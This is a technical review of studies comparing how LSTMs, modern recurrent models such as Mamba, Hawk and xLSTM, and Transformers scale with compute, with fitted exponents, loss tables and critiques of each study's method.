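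The figure can't be used to compare training compute because it doesn't show how many tokens each model needs. Parameter count tracks compute per token in an LSTM, as it does in a Transformer with a short context, but total compute also depends on the number of tokens. Kaplan and colleagues made their size comparisons near convergence, yet they estimate that compute-efficient training stops while the loss is still about 10% above its converged value. A plot of converged losses wouldn't show whether LSTMs learn more slowly or more quickly than Transformers before that point.

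### Compute frontiers for speech, 2021

Only one of the five studies fitted a compute frontier to both architectures, and it used sound instead of text. In *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models*, Droppo and Elibol (2021) of Amazon used 23,000 hours of English voice commands and queries recorded in people's homes. They represented each hundredth of a second, called a frame, by 64 numbers giving the strength of the sound in different frequency bands. After reading each frame, the model had to produce ten consecutive frames, starting with the one it had just read. The training objective was the L1 loss, the sum of the absolute differences between the model's numbers and the true ones.

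The LSTM and Transformer versions had the same kind of input and output layers and differed in the stack between them. Every LSTM layer after the first had a residual connection, which adds the layer's input to its output and makes deep stacks easier to train. Depth and width grew together, with width set to 256 times the number of layers for LSTMs and 64 times for Transformers, the ratios that worked best in preliminary tests. A Transformer with 11 layers was 704 units wide and had about 65 million parameters in its stack. An LSTM stack with about as many parameters would have 5 layers of 1,280 units.

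| | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent of the compute frontier | 0.167 | 0.197 |
| Loss floor | 0.306 | 0.306 |
| Extra compute to halve the reducible loss | 64-fold | 34-fold |

The LSTMs were better at small sizes. Droppo and Elibol projected that the Transformers would overtake them if the trends continued, but did not say at what compute. With these exponents, the compute multiplier shifts in the Transformer's favor by a factor of 1.4 for each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute, or about 8 for a millionfold increase.

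The size of the difference in exponents is uncertain because the losses were so close to the floor. Droppo and Elibol's formula for fully trained Transformers gives a loss of about 0.336 for a model with 2 layers and 0.317 for one with 11. Their floor in that analysis was 0.316 instead of 0.306, a discrepancy they attribute to limited precision. This discrepancy is about half the improvement from the smallest model to the largest, so a small error in the floor could change both exponents a great deal. Such an error is less likely to reverse their order, since both architectures share the floor.

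The training settings also leave room for doubt. Droppo and Elibol describe one learning-rate schedule and a batch of 64 sequences for all their models, and they give no error bars for the exponents. Their compute count omits attention, as Kaplan's does, but this is a smaller concern because the omission would tend to lower the Transformer's exponent rather than raise it.

The numbers do not apply to text, because L1 loss on audio features is not a cross-entropy and its floor is unrelated to the entropy of language. But text may show the same pattern, in which the LSTM has the lower loss at small scale and the shallower slope. Predicting the next tenth of a second of sound probably depends mostly on the sound just before it, so an LSTM should lose little by forgetting the rest. If so, forgetting does not fully explain the shallower slope, and the LSTM may also make poorer use of added layers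 and width.

### Data exponents for translation, 2022

Bansal, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Data Scaling Laws in NMT*, came to a conclusion much closer to that of Hestness and colleagues. NMT stands for neural machine translation, in which an encoder typically reads the source sentence and a decoder writes the translation. They compared three designs with about 300 million parameters each: a Transformer encoder and decoder, a Transformer encoder with an LSTM decoder, and a single Transformer decoder that handles both sentences. They trained them to translate English into German on 1 million to 512 million sentence pairs and fitted the law

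L(D) = A (1/D + K)^p

where D is the number of pairs in millions. While D is small, 1/D dominates and the loss falls as D^(−p). Once D is well above 1/K, the model's limited capacity takes over, and the loss levels off at A K^p.

| Architecture | A | K | p | Loss with unlimited data, A K^p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer encoder and decoder | 1.969 | 0.057 | 0.285 | 0.87 |
| Transformer encoder, LSTM decoder | 2.011 | 0.078 | 0.285 | 0.97 |
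| Transformer decoder only | 1.817 | 0.11 | 0.285 | 0.97 |

A single exponent, 0.285, fitted all three. When data is the bottleneck, the model with the LSTM decoder therefore needs only a constant 1.08 times as much data as the standard Transformer to reach the same loss, since (2.011/1.969)^(1/0.285) ≈ 1.08. Bansal and colleagues also found that one exponent was enough for Chinese-to-English translation. They concluded that more data can make up for a slightly worse architecture.

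This was an easy test for a recurrent model. The encoder was still a Transformer, so the LSTM didn't have to rely on its own state alone to retain the source sentence. The texts were also short, with about 28 billion tokens across 512 million pairs, or about 54 per pair. Kaplan's LSTMs had done about as well as Transformers on tokens early in the context, and nearly all tokens in sentence translation come early.

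The experiment also could not reliably detect small differences in the fitted exponent, p. Bansal and colleagues estimated that random variation of 2% in the loss produces a standard deviation of 0.02 in p. If the LSTM's exponent were lower in the same proportion as in Droppo and Elibol's speech models, it would be 0.24 instead of 0.285, which is not far outside the noise. The curves bend at about 18 million pairs for the standard Transformer and 13 million for the LSTM version, so the smaller datasets largely determine p.

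The last column of the table matters more for compute. With the same number of parameters and unlimited data, the loss of the model with the LSTM decoder would level off about 0.1 nats higher. Extra compute has to be divided between larger models and more data, and we can't tell from the shared exponent how quickly a larger LSTM decoder would close that gap. Bansal and colleagues caution that they don't know whether their finding holds for very different architectures.

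### Changes of rank among Transformer variants, 2022

In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022) tested the broadest range of designs and found that slopes did differ. They trained over 100 models, with 15 million to 40 billion parameters, on the same web text and for the same number of steps. The designs included the standard Transformer, variants with modified layers, models that replace attention with convolutions (weighted sums over nearby tokens), and MLP-Mixers, which mix tokens with fixed learned weights.

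None of the models in this study was recurrent over time. The Universal Transformer is recurrent only in depth. It applies the same layer repeatedly at every position in the text, and each pass can attend to other tokens. People who cite this study as evidence about LSTMs are therefore extrapolating.

The table shows losses in nats per token for six of the designs. The standard Transformer ranges from 16 million to 2.9 billion parameters.

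| Architecture | Tiny | Small | Base | Large | XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Transformer | 2.47 | 2.02 | 1.75 | 1.61 | 1.49 |
| Mixture of softmaxes | 2.37 | 1.98 | 1.70 | 1.56 | 1.45 |
| Gated linear units | 2.35 | 1.97 | 1.71 | 1.56 | 1.49 |
| Evolved Transformer | 2.45 | 2.04 | 1.79 | 1.62 | 1.55 |
| Lightweight convolutions | 2.50 | 2.10 | 1.95 | 1.76 | 1.75 |
| Performer | 2.88 | 2.44 | 2.23 | 2.16 | not listed |

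The mixture of softmaxes, a Transformer with a more flexible output layer, beat the standard Transformer at every size. Gated linear units, which change the feed-forward layers, gave a lead that had disappeared by the largest size. The Evolved Transformer, found by automated search, was slightly ahead at the tiny size and behind at all others. Lightweight convolutions were almost level with the standard Transformer at the smallest size and 0.26 nats behind at the largest.

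The Performer is the closest of these designs to a recurrent model. It scores keys by a product of transformed queries and keys, so a decoder can keep a running sum of value-key products and multiply it by each new query. Apart from normalization, this is the mLSTM update with both gates fixed at 1, which adds each new token to a fixed-size state without decaying earlier entries.

Tay and colleagues fitted a straight line to each design's performance against compute and got slopes of 0.54 for the Transformer, 0.50 for the Universal Transformer and 0.25 for the Performer. The listed losses suggest a smaller difference in slope between the Performer and the Transformer. Over the Performer's four sizes, its loss falls by about 0.49 nats for each tenfold increase in compute, against 0.59 for the Transformer over the same sizes. Interpolating between the Transformer's losses, I estimate that the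 Performer needs more compute to reach the same loss at every size: about 3 times as much at Small, 5 times at Base and 13 times at Large, while its own compute rises only about ninefold.

These figures come from models trained for the same number of steps, not from compute-optimal frontiers. Tay and colleagues also trained every design with the same optimizer and learning-rate schedule, closely following a Transformer recipe, which may have favored the standard Transformer. The Performer's poor results therefore only suggest that recurrent models might have similar problems. The Performer also lacks the gates that let LSTMs and newer recurrent models discard old information.

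### What was still open in 2022

Two architectures can have the same exponent for data but different exponents for compute. Suppose a recurrent model shared the data exponent of 0.28 in Hoffmann's law for Transformers, as the translation results would suggest, but its exponent for model size was only 0.24 instead of 0.34, because it gained less from added parameters. Its compute exponent would then be 0.129 instead of 0.154, or 84% of the Transformer's. Droppo and Elibol found a ratio of 85% in their speech experiments.

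The numbers in this example are invented, because none of the five studies measured both exponents for an LSTM on text. Nor did any of them train LSTMs and Transformers on the same text and compare them at equal compute, using the best model size and amount of data for each. It was also unclear whether the Transformer's advantage on text would still grow with compute if the context were too short for an LSTM's memory to matter much.

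## Does the classic LSTM have a worse exponent on text?

Gundlach and colleagues made the missing comparison in 2025 by training LSTMs and Transformers on C4, a large collection of web text, and fitting a compute frontier to each. The LSTM's exponent was 0.067, compared with 0.093 for a modern Transformer. If these numbers hold at large scale, the switch from LSTMs to Transformers accounts for most of the 2012 to 2023 gains in training efficiency that the team could trace.

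### The experiment

All the models used the same tokenizer and read sequences of 128 tokens. The LSTMs had a single layer of the standard cell and widths from 16 to 384. The Transformers had widths from 16 to 256, with one layer for every 16 units of width, and came in two versions. The modern version used components that are now common. The 2017-style version used an older activation function, position encoding, normalization and learning-rate schedule.

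Gundlach and colleagues trained each model on 40 tokens per parameter, twice Hoffmann and colleagues' ratio for Chinchilla, so that no run would stop before its most efficient point. For each amount of compute, they took the lowest loss that any model reached at any stage of its training. They then subtracted a floor of 1.9 nats and fitted a power law to the points from 10^16 FLOPs upward.

| Architecture | Exponent | Coefficient | Extra compute to halve the reducible loss |
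|---|---|---|---|
| Modern Transformer | 0.093 | 86.2 | 1,700-fold |
| 2017-style Transformer | 0.089 | 74.9 | 2,400-fold |
| One-layer LSTM | 0.067 | 39.7 | 31,000-fold |

The second Transformer serves as a control. Changing four components at once moved the exponent by only 0.004, and training the modern Transformer with an older optimizer also left it about the same. The method therefore doesn't give a different exponent after every change, which makes the LSTM's much lower exponent more interesting.

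### How fast the gap grows

With the fits for the LSTM and the modern Transformer, the formula for the compute multiplier becomes

M(C) = (39.7/86.2)^(1/0.093) · C^(1 − 0.067/0.093) ≈ 0.00024 · C^0.28

where C is the LSTM's compute in FLOPs. The multiplier nearly doubles with each tenfold increase in compute.

| LSTM compute (FLOPs) | LSTM loss | Modern Transformer's loss at the same compute | Multiplier, modern Transformer | Multiplier, 2017-style Transformer |
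|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | 5.26 | 4.70 | 7 | 7 |
| 10^17 | 4.78 | 4.16 | 14 | 13 |
| 10^22 | 3.23 | 2.68 | 340 | 220 |

Gundlach and colleagues give multipliers at fixed losses instead. Theirs are 7.9 at a reducible loss of 3.4 nats and 29 at 2.5 nats, while the constants in the first table give 6.8 and 25. Rounding an exponent to three decimal places can shift the multiplier by about 20% at these scales, so the two sets of figures agree within rounding error. An earlier version of their paper gave 6.3 and 26.

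Only the smaller of these two multipliers rests on LSTMs that the team trained. According to the fit, an LSTM reaches a reducible loss of 3.4 nats at about 8 × 10^15 FLOPs, near the start of the fitted range. Reading the multiplier directly from the training curves, without any fit, gave 5.9. To reach a reducible loss of 2.5 nats, an LSTM would need about 8 × 10^17 FLOPs. The largest LSTM had 20.5 million parameters and trained on about 820 million tokens, so it used about 10^17 FLOPs by the 6ND rule. The multiplier of 29 therefore compares a Transformer within the measured range with an LSTM that would need about eight times the compute of any in the study. The multiplier of 340 at 10^22 FLOPs requires extending the LSTM's line by a factor of 100,000 in compute.

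The LSTM's exponent is thus estimated from about one order of magnitude of compute, from 10^16 to 10^17 FLOPs. Over this range, its fitted loss falls from 5.26 to 4.78 nats. If it had started at 5.26 and fallen with the Transformer's exponent, it would have ended at 4.61. The difference in exponent therefore amounts to 0.17 nats at the upper end, and any flaw in the setup that raised the loss of the largest LSTMs by that much more than the loss of the smaller ones could produce it.

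The statistical error on the exponents is at most 0.001, but Gundlach and colleagues expect tuning, the assumed floor and the dataset to matter more. To see how much, they varied the gap between the exponents by 25% in either direction while holding the loss at 10^16 FLOPs fixed. The same variation would put the multiplier at 10^22 FLOPs between 130 and 890.

### How strong was the LSTM baseline?

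Recurrence used little of the compute in this experiment's LSTMs. A one-layer LSTM of width d has about 8d² weights in its recurrent layer. At a width of 384, that is 1.2 million weights, compared with 19.3 million in the embedding table. The same table is also the output layer, so about 94% of the compute in the largest LSTM was used to score the vocabulary.

The Transformers' parameters are better balanced between the layers and the vocabulary table because these models get deeper as they get wider. Their layers hold about d³ parameters in total, where d is the width, so at a width of 224 the layers and the table already have 11 million each. The LSTM's recurrent layer would not match its table until a width of about 6,300, when the model would have more than 600 million parameters. In the range that Gundlach and colleagues tested, enlarging the LSTM mostly lengthens the vectors for the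 same vocabulary.

This may explain an apparent conflict with Kaplan and colleagues, whose LSTMs did about as well as Transformers on early tokens. In a context of only 128 tokens, forgetting should hurt an LSTM little, yet in the table above its loss is 0.56 nats higher than the Transformer's at 10^16 FLOPs. Kaplan's team compared models with equal numbers of non-embedding parameters. At equal compute, an LSTM of the kind tested here has far fewer of these than a Transformer.

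Researchers had built better-proportioned LSTMs before the Transformer existed. *Exploring the Limits of Language Modeling* (2016) describes networks with 8,192 units of state, compressed to 1,024 or 2,048 numbers before the output layer, which allows a large recurrent layer without an equally wide vocabulary table. A two-layer network with 1.8 billion parameters outperformed a one-layer network with 3.3 billion, reaching a perplexity of 30.6 rather than 32.2 on a benchmark of a billion words. (Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better.) Depth may not be the only cause, because the two networks also compressed the state by different amounts.

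Gundlach and colleagues also trained two-layer LSTMs, which had a higher loss than the one-layer LSTMs at every size, and a lower exponent. They also point out that a single layer agrees with Droppo and Elibol's rule for speech models of one LSTM layer per 256 units of width, which gives 1.5 layers at a width of 384. Both points support using one layer at the sizes they trained, but they don't justify extending the one-layer line to 10^22 FLOPs, because the same rule would call for many more layers in an LSTM of that size.

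The training method may also have handicapped the LSTMs. Training a recurrent network involves tracing each error back through earlier states and adjusting the weights that contributed to it. Gundlach and colleagues cut this trace every 32 tokens. The LSTMs could still carry information across a cut, but they got no direct training signal for doing so, while the Transformers could learn from dependencies across all 128 tokens. If larger LSTMs gain more from context, as larger Transformers do, the cut would hurt the largest ones most and lower the exponent.

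The truncation length and most of the LSTM's other settings come from *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (2017), which studied small datasets such as Penn Treebank and Wikitext-2. Its main finding was that standard LSTMs, after a large automated search for good settings, beat newer designs that had seemed superior. This makes the paper a reasonable source of settings for a strong LSTM of the period, but it also means that a ranking of architectures can depend on how well each one is tuned.

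One of the inherited settings, dropout, made the LSTMs much worse. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training, and the older LSTMs relied on it to avoid memorizing small datasets. When Gundlach and colleagues removed it, the loss of a 3.3-million-parameter LSTM fell from 6.5 to 5.9 nats. By their LSTM fit, an improvement of that size would otherwise take about eight times the compute, which is more than the LSTM's entire disadvantage at 10^16 FLOPs. They kept the batch size of 128 sequences at every width. They also ran the optimizer without momentum for the LSTMs, as the 2017 study recommends, but with momentum for the Transformers. Their search for learning rates stopped at a width of 256, so they used extrapolated rates for the four widest LSTMs, which matter most for the upper end of the line.

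Gundlach and colleagues concede that better settings could narrow the gap or even change the scaling. They give an example from training Transformers, where researchers long considered stochastic gradient descent, a simple older optimizer, much worse than Adam. Recent work then found settings with which it performed almost as well.

### LSTM cells in a Transformer's body

One experiment suggests that the layers around the LSTM cell matter a great deal. In *The Languini Kitchen*, Stanić, Ashley and colleagues (2023) replaced the attention layers of a Transformer similar to GPT-2 with LSTM cells and kept everything else, including the feed-forward layers and the residual connections. They trained both the Transformer and the LSTM version on books, in sequences of 512 tokens.

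The standard LSTM cell was too slow for these experiments. On the same graphics card, an LSTM with about 110 million parameters processed 1,462 tokens per second, while the Transformer processed 55,416. Stanić and colleagues therefore removed the connections from the previous output to the gates, which makes the update linear in the state. This "quasi-LSTM", with a partly parallel implementation, processed 11,143 tokens per second.

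They report that the quasi-LSTM scales better than the Transformer and overtakes it after roughly 2 × 10^18 FLOPs, but their results don't support the second claim. The best quasi-LSTM had a perplexity per byte of 2.215 after 2.4 × 10^18 FLOPs, while the Transformer reached 2.197 after 1.5 × 10^18. At the two largest quasi-LSTM budgets, the Transformer needed about half the compute to reach the same perplexity.

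The steeper slope is also doubtful. Stanić and colleagues fitted perplexity against the logarithm of compute without subtracting a floor, which favors the weaker model, and the quasi-LSTM's runs covered a lower range of compute. Converting their first and last results for each model to nats per byte and subtracting a plausible floor of 0.45 gives exponents of about 0.14 for the quasi-LSTM and 0.13 for the Transformer, which are too close to distinguish with so few runs.

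Still, a twofold disadvantage is small compared with the 33-fold one that the fits from Gundlach and colleagues would give an LSTM at 2.4 × 10^18 FLOPs. The best quasi-LSTM had 12 layers, each with its own feed-forward part, which meant that much more of its compute went into processing the text. But it also lacked the nonlinear recurrence that defines the classic LSTM.

### Solving a nonlinear recurrence in parallel

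Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *ParaRNN*, found a way to keep the nonlinearity and still train large models. Instead of computing the states one after another, the team, at Apple, treats the states at all L positions as the unknowns in a single system of equations,

h(t) = f(h(t−1), x(t)) for t = 1, 2, …, L

where x(t) is the layer's input at token t and f is the cell's update rule. They solve the system by Newton's method, which starts from a guess and improves it repeatedly:

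1. Guess all the states at once, by applying f to each input as if the previous state were zero.
2. Measure the error at each position, r(t) = f(h(t−1), x(t)) − h(t), using the current guesses.
3. Approximate f near those guesses by a linear function. Its slope is the Jacobian J(t), the matrix of derivatives of the new state with respect to the previous one. The corrections δ to the guesses must then satisfy δ(t) = J(t) δ(t−1) + r(t).
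4. Solve for all the corrections, add them to the guesses and return to step 2.

The equation in step 3 is a linear recurrence, even though f is not linear. The computer can therefore combine neighboring positions into pairs, then pairs into groups of four, and so on. A sequence of 2,048 tokens takes 11 such rounds instead of 2,048 consecutive steps. In theory, Newton's method might need as many repetitions as there are tokens, and would then save no time. For the cells that Danieli and colleagues used, three repetitions were enough at both the start and end of training. The method ran up to 665 times faster than computing the states in order.

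However, it requires a simpler cell. In a standard LSTM, every entry of the state can influence every other entry at the next token, so J(t) is a full matrix, and the number of operations needed to multiply two such matrices is proportional to the cube of the state's size. Danieli and colleagues restricted the matrices that act on the state to be diagonal, so each unit of the state responds only to its own past and to the input, and different units mix only in the feed-forward layers that follow. Their LSTM also has a single gate for forgetting and storing, so the more of the old contents it forgets, the more of the new candidate it stores. They simplified the GRU (gated recurrent unit), a relative of the LSTM that has no separate cell, in the same way.

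They replaced the attention in a Transformer design with these cells, and added a short convolution over neighboring tokens and a gated normalization step, both from Mamba. The resulting models had 24 or 32 layers, far more than the single layer that Gundlach and colleagues tested, but these models' gates depend on the previous state, as in a classic LSTM.

### Results from 400 million to 7 billion parameters

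Danieli and colleagues trained each architecture at four sizes with a context of 2,048 tokens and scaled the training data roughly in line with the Chinchilla ratio. The table gives the final perplexities.

| Model size | Training tokens | Transformer | LSTM | GRU | Mamba2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million | 10.5 billion | 17.00 | 18.40 | 18.56 | 16.49 |
| 1 billion | 28.8 billion | 12.90 | 13.11 | 13.20 | 12.26 |
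| 2.9 billion | 57.7 billion | 10.97 | 10.87 | 10.92 | 10.13 |
| 7 billion | 138.4 billion | 9.55 | 9.16 | 9.19 | 8.62 |

The LSTM starts behind the Transformer but overtakes it as the models grow. When the reported figures are converted to nats by taking logarithms, the LSTM is 0.08 behind at the smallest size, 0.02 behind at 1 billion parameters, 0.01 ahead at 2.9 billion and 0.04 ahead at 7 billion. Mamba2, a linear recurrent model, beats the LSTM at every size, by 0.11 nats at the smallest and by 0.06 to 0.07 at the three larger ones.

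By the 6ND rule, these runs span about 2.6 × 10^19 to 5.6 × 10^21 FLOPs. The smallest and largest models give the LSTM an exponent about 20% higher than the Transformer's, whether the floor is 1.7 or 1.9 nats. This estimate is weak because it comes from only four sizes and depends heavily on the largest Transformer. If better tuning lowered that model's loss by 0.08 nats, the two exponents would be equal.

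There are some signs that the Transformer's tuning was imperfect, so it would be rash to conclude that LSTMs scale better. Danieli and colleagues tried only three learning rates for each model. The best one for the Transformer rose from 0.002 at 1 billion parameters to 0.003 at 7 billion, whereas Porian and colleagues found that larger Transformers need lower rates. The 7-billion-parameter recurrent models also had smoother training curves than the Transformer and Mamba2.

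But errors of this size are too small to reconcile the extrapolation from small LSTMs with the largest run. At that run's compute, the fits from Gundlach and colleagues predict that an LSTM would be 0.57 nats behind a modern Transformer, with a multiplier of about 290. The 7-billion-parameter LSTM was instead slightly ahead, in a context 16 times as long. So the low exponent seems to be a property of one-layer LSTMs with settings from 2017, not of gated nonlinear recurrence in general.

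The nonlinearity doesn't seem to lower the loss either. In a separate test, single-layer LSTM and GRU models learned to detect perfectly whether a binary string has an odd number of ones, while a single-layer Mamba2 did no better than chance. Yet Mamba2 was the better language model at every size. *M²RNN* (2026) reports a similar ranking for models with 7 billion parameters, about 1 billion of them active per token. A GRU version had a perplexity of 14.80, against 14.94 for a Transformer, but it did significantly worse than the linear recurrent models, possibly because its state is so much smaller.

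An LSTM that matches a Transformer's loss at equal FLOPs can still take longer to train. At every size, each training step of Danieli and colleagues' parallel LSTM took 1.4 to 1.5 times as long as the Transformer's.

It is less clear which change made the LSTM competitive. Compared with the one-layer models, the new ones have more layers, add feed-forward parts and convolutions, and simplify the recurrence. Danieli and colleagues did not vary these changes one at a time in their language models. Training LSTMs with full state matrices inside the same Transformer design would show whether the simplification matters, but their method can't handle those cells efficiently.

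## Do modern recurrent models scale like Transformers?

Two large studies, by Shen and colleagues in 2024 and by Beck and colleagues in 2025, fitted compute exponents to linear recurrent models and to Transformers trained on the same text. In both, the Transformer's exponent is 2% to 6% larger, but the recurrent models have lower loss. The fits imply that the recurrent models' advantage shrinks slowly as compute grows, although the difference in exponents is small enough that either the way researchers count attention's compute or the lack of a loss floor in the fits could produce it. Earlier comparisons included loss curves but no exponents.

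### Mamba and Hawk

Gu and Dao (2023) reported that Mamba was the first model without attention to match a strong Transformer. Older linear recurrent models updated their state by the same fixed rule at every token. Mamba's rule depends on the current input, so the model can store a name and skip a filler word. In a test with models of about 350 million parameters, this change lowered perplexity from 10.56 to 8.69, a drop in loss of 0.19 nats. If loss falls with compute at an exponent of 0.05, typical of fits without a loss floor, the same gain would otherwise take five to six times the compute.

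To compare how Mamba and Transformers scale, Gu and Dao trained models with 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters on the Pile, a public collection of text. They used about 20 tokens per parameter, so training compute ranged from roughly 2 × 10^18 to 2 × 10^20 FLOPs. One Transformer baseline followed GPT-3's design and training settings. The other, Transformer++, had newer position encodings and feed-forward layers and a learning rate five times as high. Mamba beat the GPT-3-style baseline and matched Transformer++, particularly at longer context lengths. Gu and Dao published no scaling exponents and cautioned that their models were small.

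The paper is better known for the finding that Mamba matches Transformers twice its size. That result comes from scores on question-answering and similar tasks, where the main Transformer baseline was Pythia, an openly released series, rather than Transformer++. Mamba's lead over Pythia in held-out loss shrinks with size, from 0.18 nats at about 400 million parameters to 0.08 at 2.8 billion.

Mamba and Transformer++ shared a training recipe, which may not have suited both equally well. In a separate experiment on DNA sequences, Gu and Dao found that the best learning rate for Mamba was four times the Transformer's. *Transformers are SSMs* (Dao and Gu, 2024) repeated the text comparison for Mamba2, again with models of up to 1.3 billion parameters and Transformer++ as the baseline.

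At Google DeepMind, De, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Griffin*, extended the range to 7 billion parameters. The paper's main model mixes recurrence with attention, but they also trained a purely recurrent one called Hawk. Its layers update their state by

h(t) = a(t) · h(t−1) + √(1 − a(t)²) · i(t) · x(t)

where x(t) is the layer's input and the gates a(t) and i(t) depend only on that input. When a(t) is close to 1, the layer keeps its state and ignores the current token.

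De and colleagues trained Hawk and a Transformer on MassiveText, the collection Hoffmann and colleagues had used, with a context of 2,048 tokens. They increased the amount of training text roughly in proportion to model size. They tuned the learning rate and two other settings on small models and worked out rules for setting them in large ones. For both architectures, held-out loss followed a power law in training FLOPs. Hawk's loss was slightly higher, but the gap appeared to close as compute grew.

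The gap between Hawk and the Transformer can narrow even if Hawk's exponent is no larger. If two architectures have the same floor and the same exponent, their reducible losses shrink by the same factor as compute grows, and so does the difference between them. From 100 million to 7 billion parameters, with text in proportion, compute grows about 4,900-fold. With Hoffmann and colleagues' exponent of 0.154 for the same collection, any gap would then shrink by 73%, even though the weaker architecture still needed the same multiple of the other's compute. De and colleagues published no exponents that could distinguish this case from one in which Hawk has the larger exponent. Their task scores show no trend either. After training on 300 billion tokens, Hawk and the Transformer averaged within a point of each other at all three sizes.

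### Three linear models and LLaMA

Shen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Linear Complexity Language Models*, did fit exponents. They compared LLaMA, Meta's openly released Transformer design, with three models whose compute grows linearly with text length. TNL reduces the weight of old information at a fixed rate, HGRN2 does so at a rate that depends on the input, and cosFormer2 doesn't do so at all. Zhen Qin, a member of the team, had led the work that introduced all three.

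They trained each design at six sizes, from 70 million to 7 billion parameters, on up to 300 billion tokens of English and Chinese text with a context of 8,192 tokens. They then fitted a power law without a floor to the lowest training loss at each level of compute. The last two columns of the table are calculated from these fits.

| Model | Exponent | LLaMA's compute relative to this model's, at a loss of 3.5 nats | The same, at 2.5 nats |
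|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.0798 | 1 | 1 |
| TNL | 0.0768 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| HGRN2 | 0.0753 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| cosFormer2 | 0.0756 | 1.5 | 1.2 |

Shen and colleagues concluded that the linear models scale about as well as Transformers. Their fits show LLaMA starting behind and catching up, but this could be because the fits omit the loss floor, which makes the architecture with the higher loss appear to improve faster. If LLaMA and HGRN2 had the same true exponent and a floor of 1.5 nats, their fitted exponents would differ by 5% to 7%, and the measured difference is 6%.

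Other results from the study suggest that differences of this size are within its margin of error. A linear model's compute is almost exactly proportional to model size times tokens, so the exponents for the best model size and the best amount of data should add up to 1. In the published fits, the sum is between 1.09 and 1.12. Shen and colleagues also used one learning rate, 0.0003, for models of every size, although Porian and colleagues found that the best rate varies several-fold.

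Part of LLaMA's disadvantage comes from how the team counted operations. Like Hoffmann's team, they counted twice as many operations for attention as Kaplan's team did, which raises LLaMA's estimated compute by 31% at 1 billion parameters and a width of 1,536.

The held-out results are noisier than the training losses. Four LLaMA models with 1 billion parameters, differing only in their ratio of width to depth, had perplexities from 19.8 to 26.5 on a set of Wikipedia articles. cosFormer2's perplexity ranged from 21.0 to 23.4 across the same variation in shape. Because the LLaMA baseline varies this much, HGRN2's perplexity of 21.0 at the same size is hard to interpret.

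### The xLSTM experiment

Beck and colleagues' ICLR 2026 study is the most thorough comparison so far. They trained 292 Transformers and 380 xLSTM models with 80 million to 7 billion parameters on 2 billion to 2 trillion tokens of filtered web text. Each run used between 2.8 × 10^18 and 8.5 × 10^22 FLOPs, and most had a context length of 8,192 tokens.

The Transformers follow the design of Llama 2, with full attention in every layer. The xLSTM models alternate feed-forward layers with mLSTM layers, which store values under keys in a matrix state. Queries and keys in the mLSTM are half as long as the values, and the parameters this saves are used for an output gate, so an mLSTM layer has almost exactly as many parameters as an attention layer of the same width. The largest model of each kind has 32 layers, a width of 4,096 and about 6.9 billion parameters, and the two differ mainly in how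 information passes between tokens.

Beck and colleagues did two sets of training runs. In the first, they trained six model sizes at fixed ratios of tokens to parameters, from 22, which is close to the Chinchilla ratio, to 2,200. In the second, they set five compute budgets from 6 × 10^18 to 6 × 10^20 FLOPs, divided each in different ways between model size and data, and fitted a parabola to the losses to find the best model size for that budget.

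The best xLSTM had a lower loss than the best Transformer at every compute budget in the first set. xLSTM also had the lower loss at every budget in the second set.

### Are the lines parallel?

For each ratio of tokens to parameters, Beck and colleagues fitted a power law without a floor to loss against compute.

| Tokens per parameter | Transformer exponent | xLSTM exponent | Transformer steeper by |
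|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 0.050 | 0.047 | 6% |
| 44 | 0.048 | 0.046 | 4% |
| 110 | 0.047 | 0.046 | 2% |
| 220 | 0.048 | 0.047 | 2% |
| 550 | 0.049 | 0.047 | 4% |
| 1,100 | not listed | 0.047 | – |

These fits show that xLSTM's lines are parallel to one another. A developer who trains a small xLSTM on far more text than is optimal can therefore expect the loss to fall with compute at the usual rate. The fits do not show whether xLSTM's lines are parallel to the Transformer's.

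The last column, calculated from the rounded exponents, shows that the slopes are nearly equal, with the Transformer's slightly steeper at every ratio that has both values. The exponents imply that over four orders of magnitude of compute, xLSTM's compute advantage shrinks by a factor of 1.8 at 22 tokens per parameter and 1.2 at 110. Beck and colleagues write that xLSTM "outscales" Transformers, which is true of the level of the loss but not of how fast it falls with compute in these fits.

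The Transformer's steeper slope probably owes more to attention, which takes a larger share of the compute in small models, than to any difference in learning. By Beck and colleagues' formulas, training a 160-million-parameter Transformer takes about 1.6 times as many operations as training an xLSTM of the same size on the same text. At 7 billion parameters, the factor is 1.15. Compute therefore grows less between the smallest and largest Transformers than between the smallest and largest xLSTMs. Even if both architectures had identical losses at equal size and data, the Transformer's exponent would be about 4% higher.

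Omitting the loss floor biases the comparison in the same direction, because the Transformer has the higher loss. Together, the two effects can account for the whole difference in the table. With exponents rounded to three decimals, there is no sign that either architecture's reducible loss falls faster for any other reason.

These values of about 0.05 aren't comparable with Gundlach and colleagues' values of 0.067 for the classic LSTM and 0.093 for the Transformer, because their fits subtract a loss floor. The lower values therefore don't show that xLSTM scales worse than the LSTM it is based on.

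### Cheaper mixing pays for a larger model

Beck and colleagues plotted loss against model size for the best models from the second set of runs, and the xLSTMs and Transformers fell close to a single line. Compute-optimal models with the same number of parameters therefore have about the same loss, whichever architecture they use. But an xLSTM needs less compute to reach that loss, so the compute used for a Transformer can train a larger xLSTM with a lower loss.

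At 10^20 FLOPs, their fits put the best Transformer at about 720 million parameters and the best xLSTM at about 1.05 billion, with both trained on about 18 billion tokens. The xLSTM can be 46% larger because passing information between tokens takes little of its compute. The next table, calculated from their formulas for a context of 8,192 tokens, shows how much that step adds to the rest of the computation.

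| Model size | Added by attention | Added by the mLSTM | Transformer's compute relative to xLSTM's, per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 billion | 58% | 2% | 1.5 |
| 1 billion | 41% | 2% | 1.4 |
| 6.9 billion | 16% | 1% | 1.15 |

If this saving were xLSTM's only advantage, the compute multiplier would equal the value in the last column. The multiplier would fall toward 1 as models grew wider at the same context length, so a very large Transformer would do as well as a very large xLSTM.

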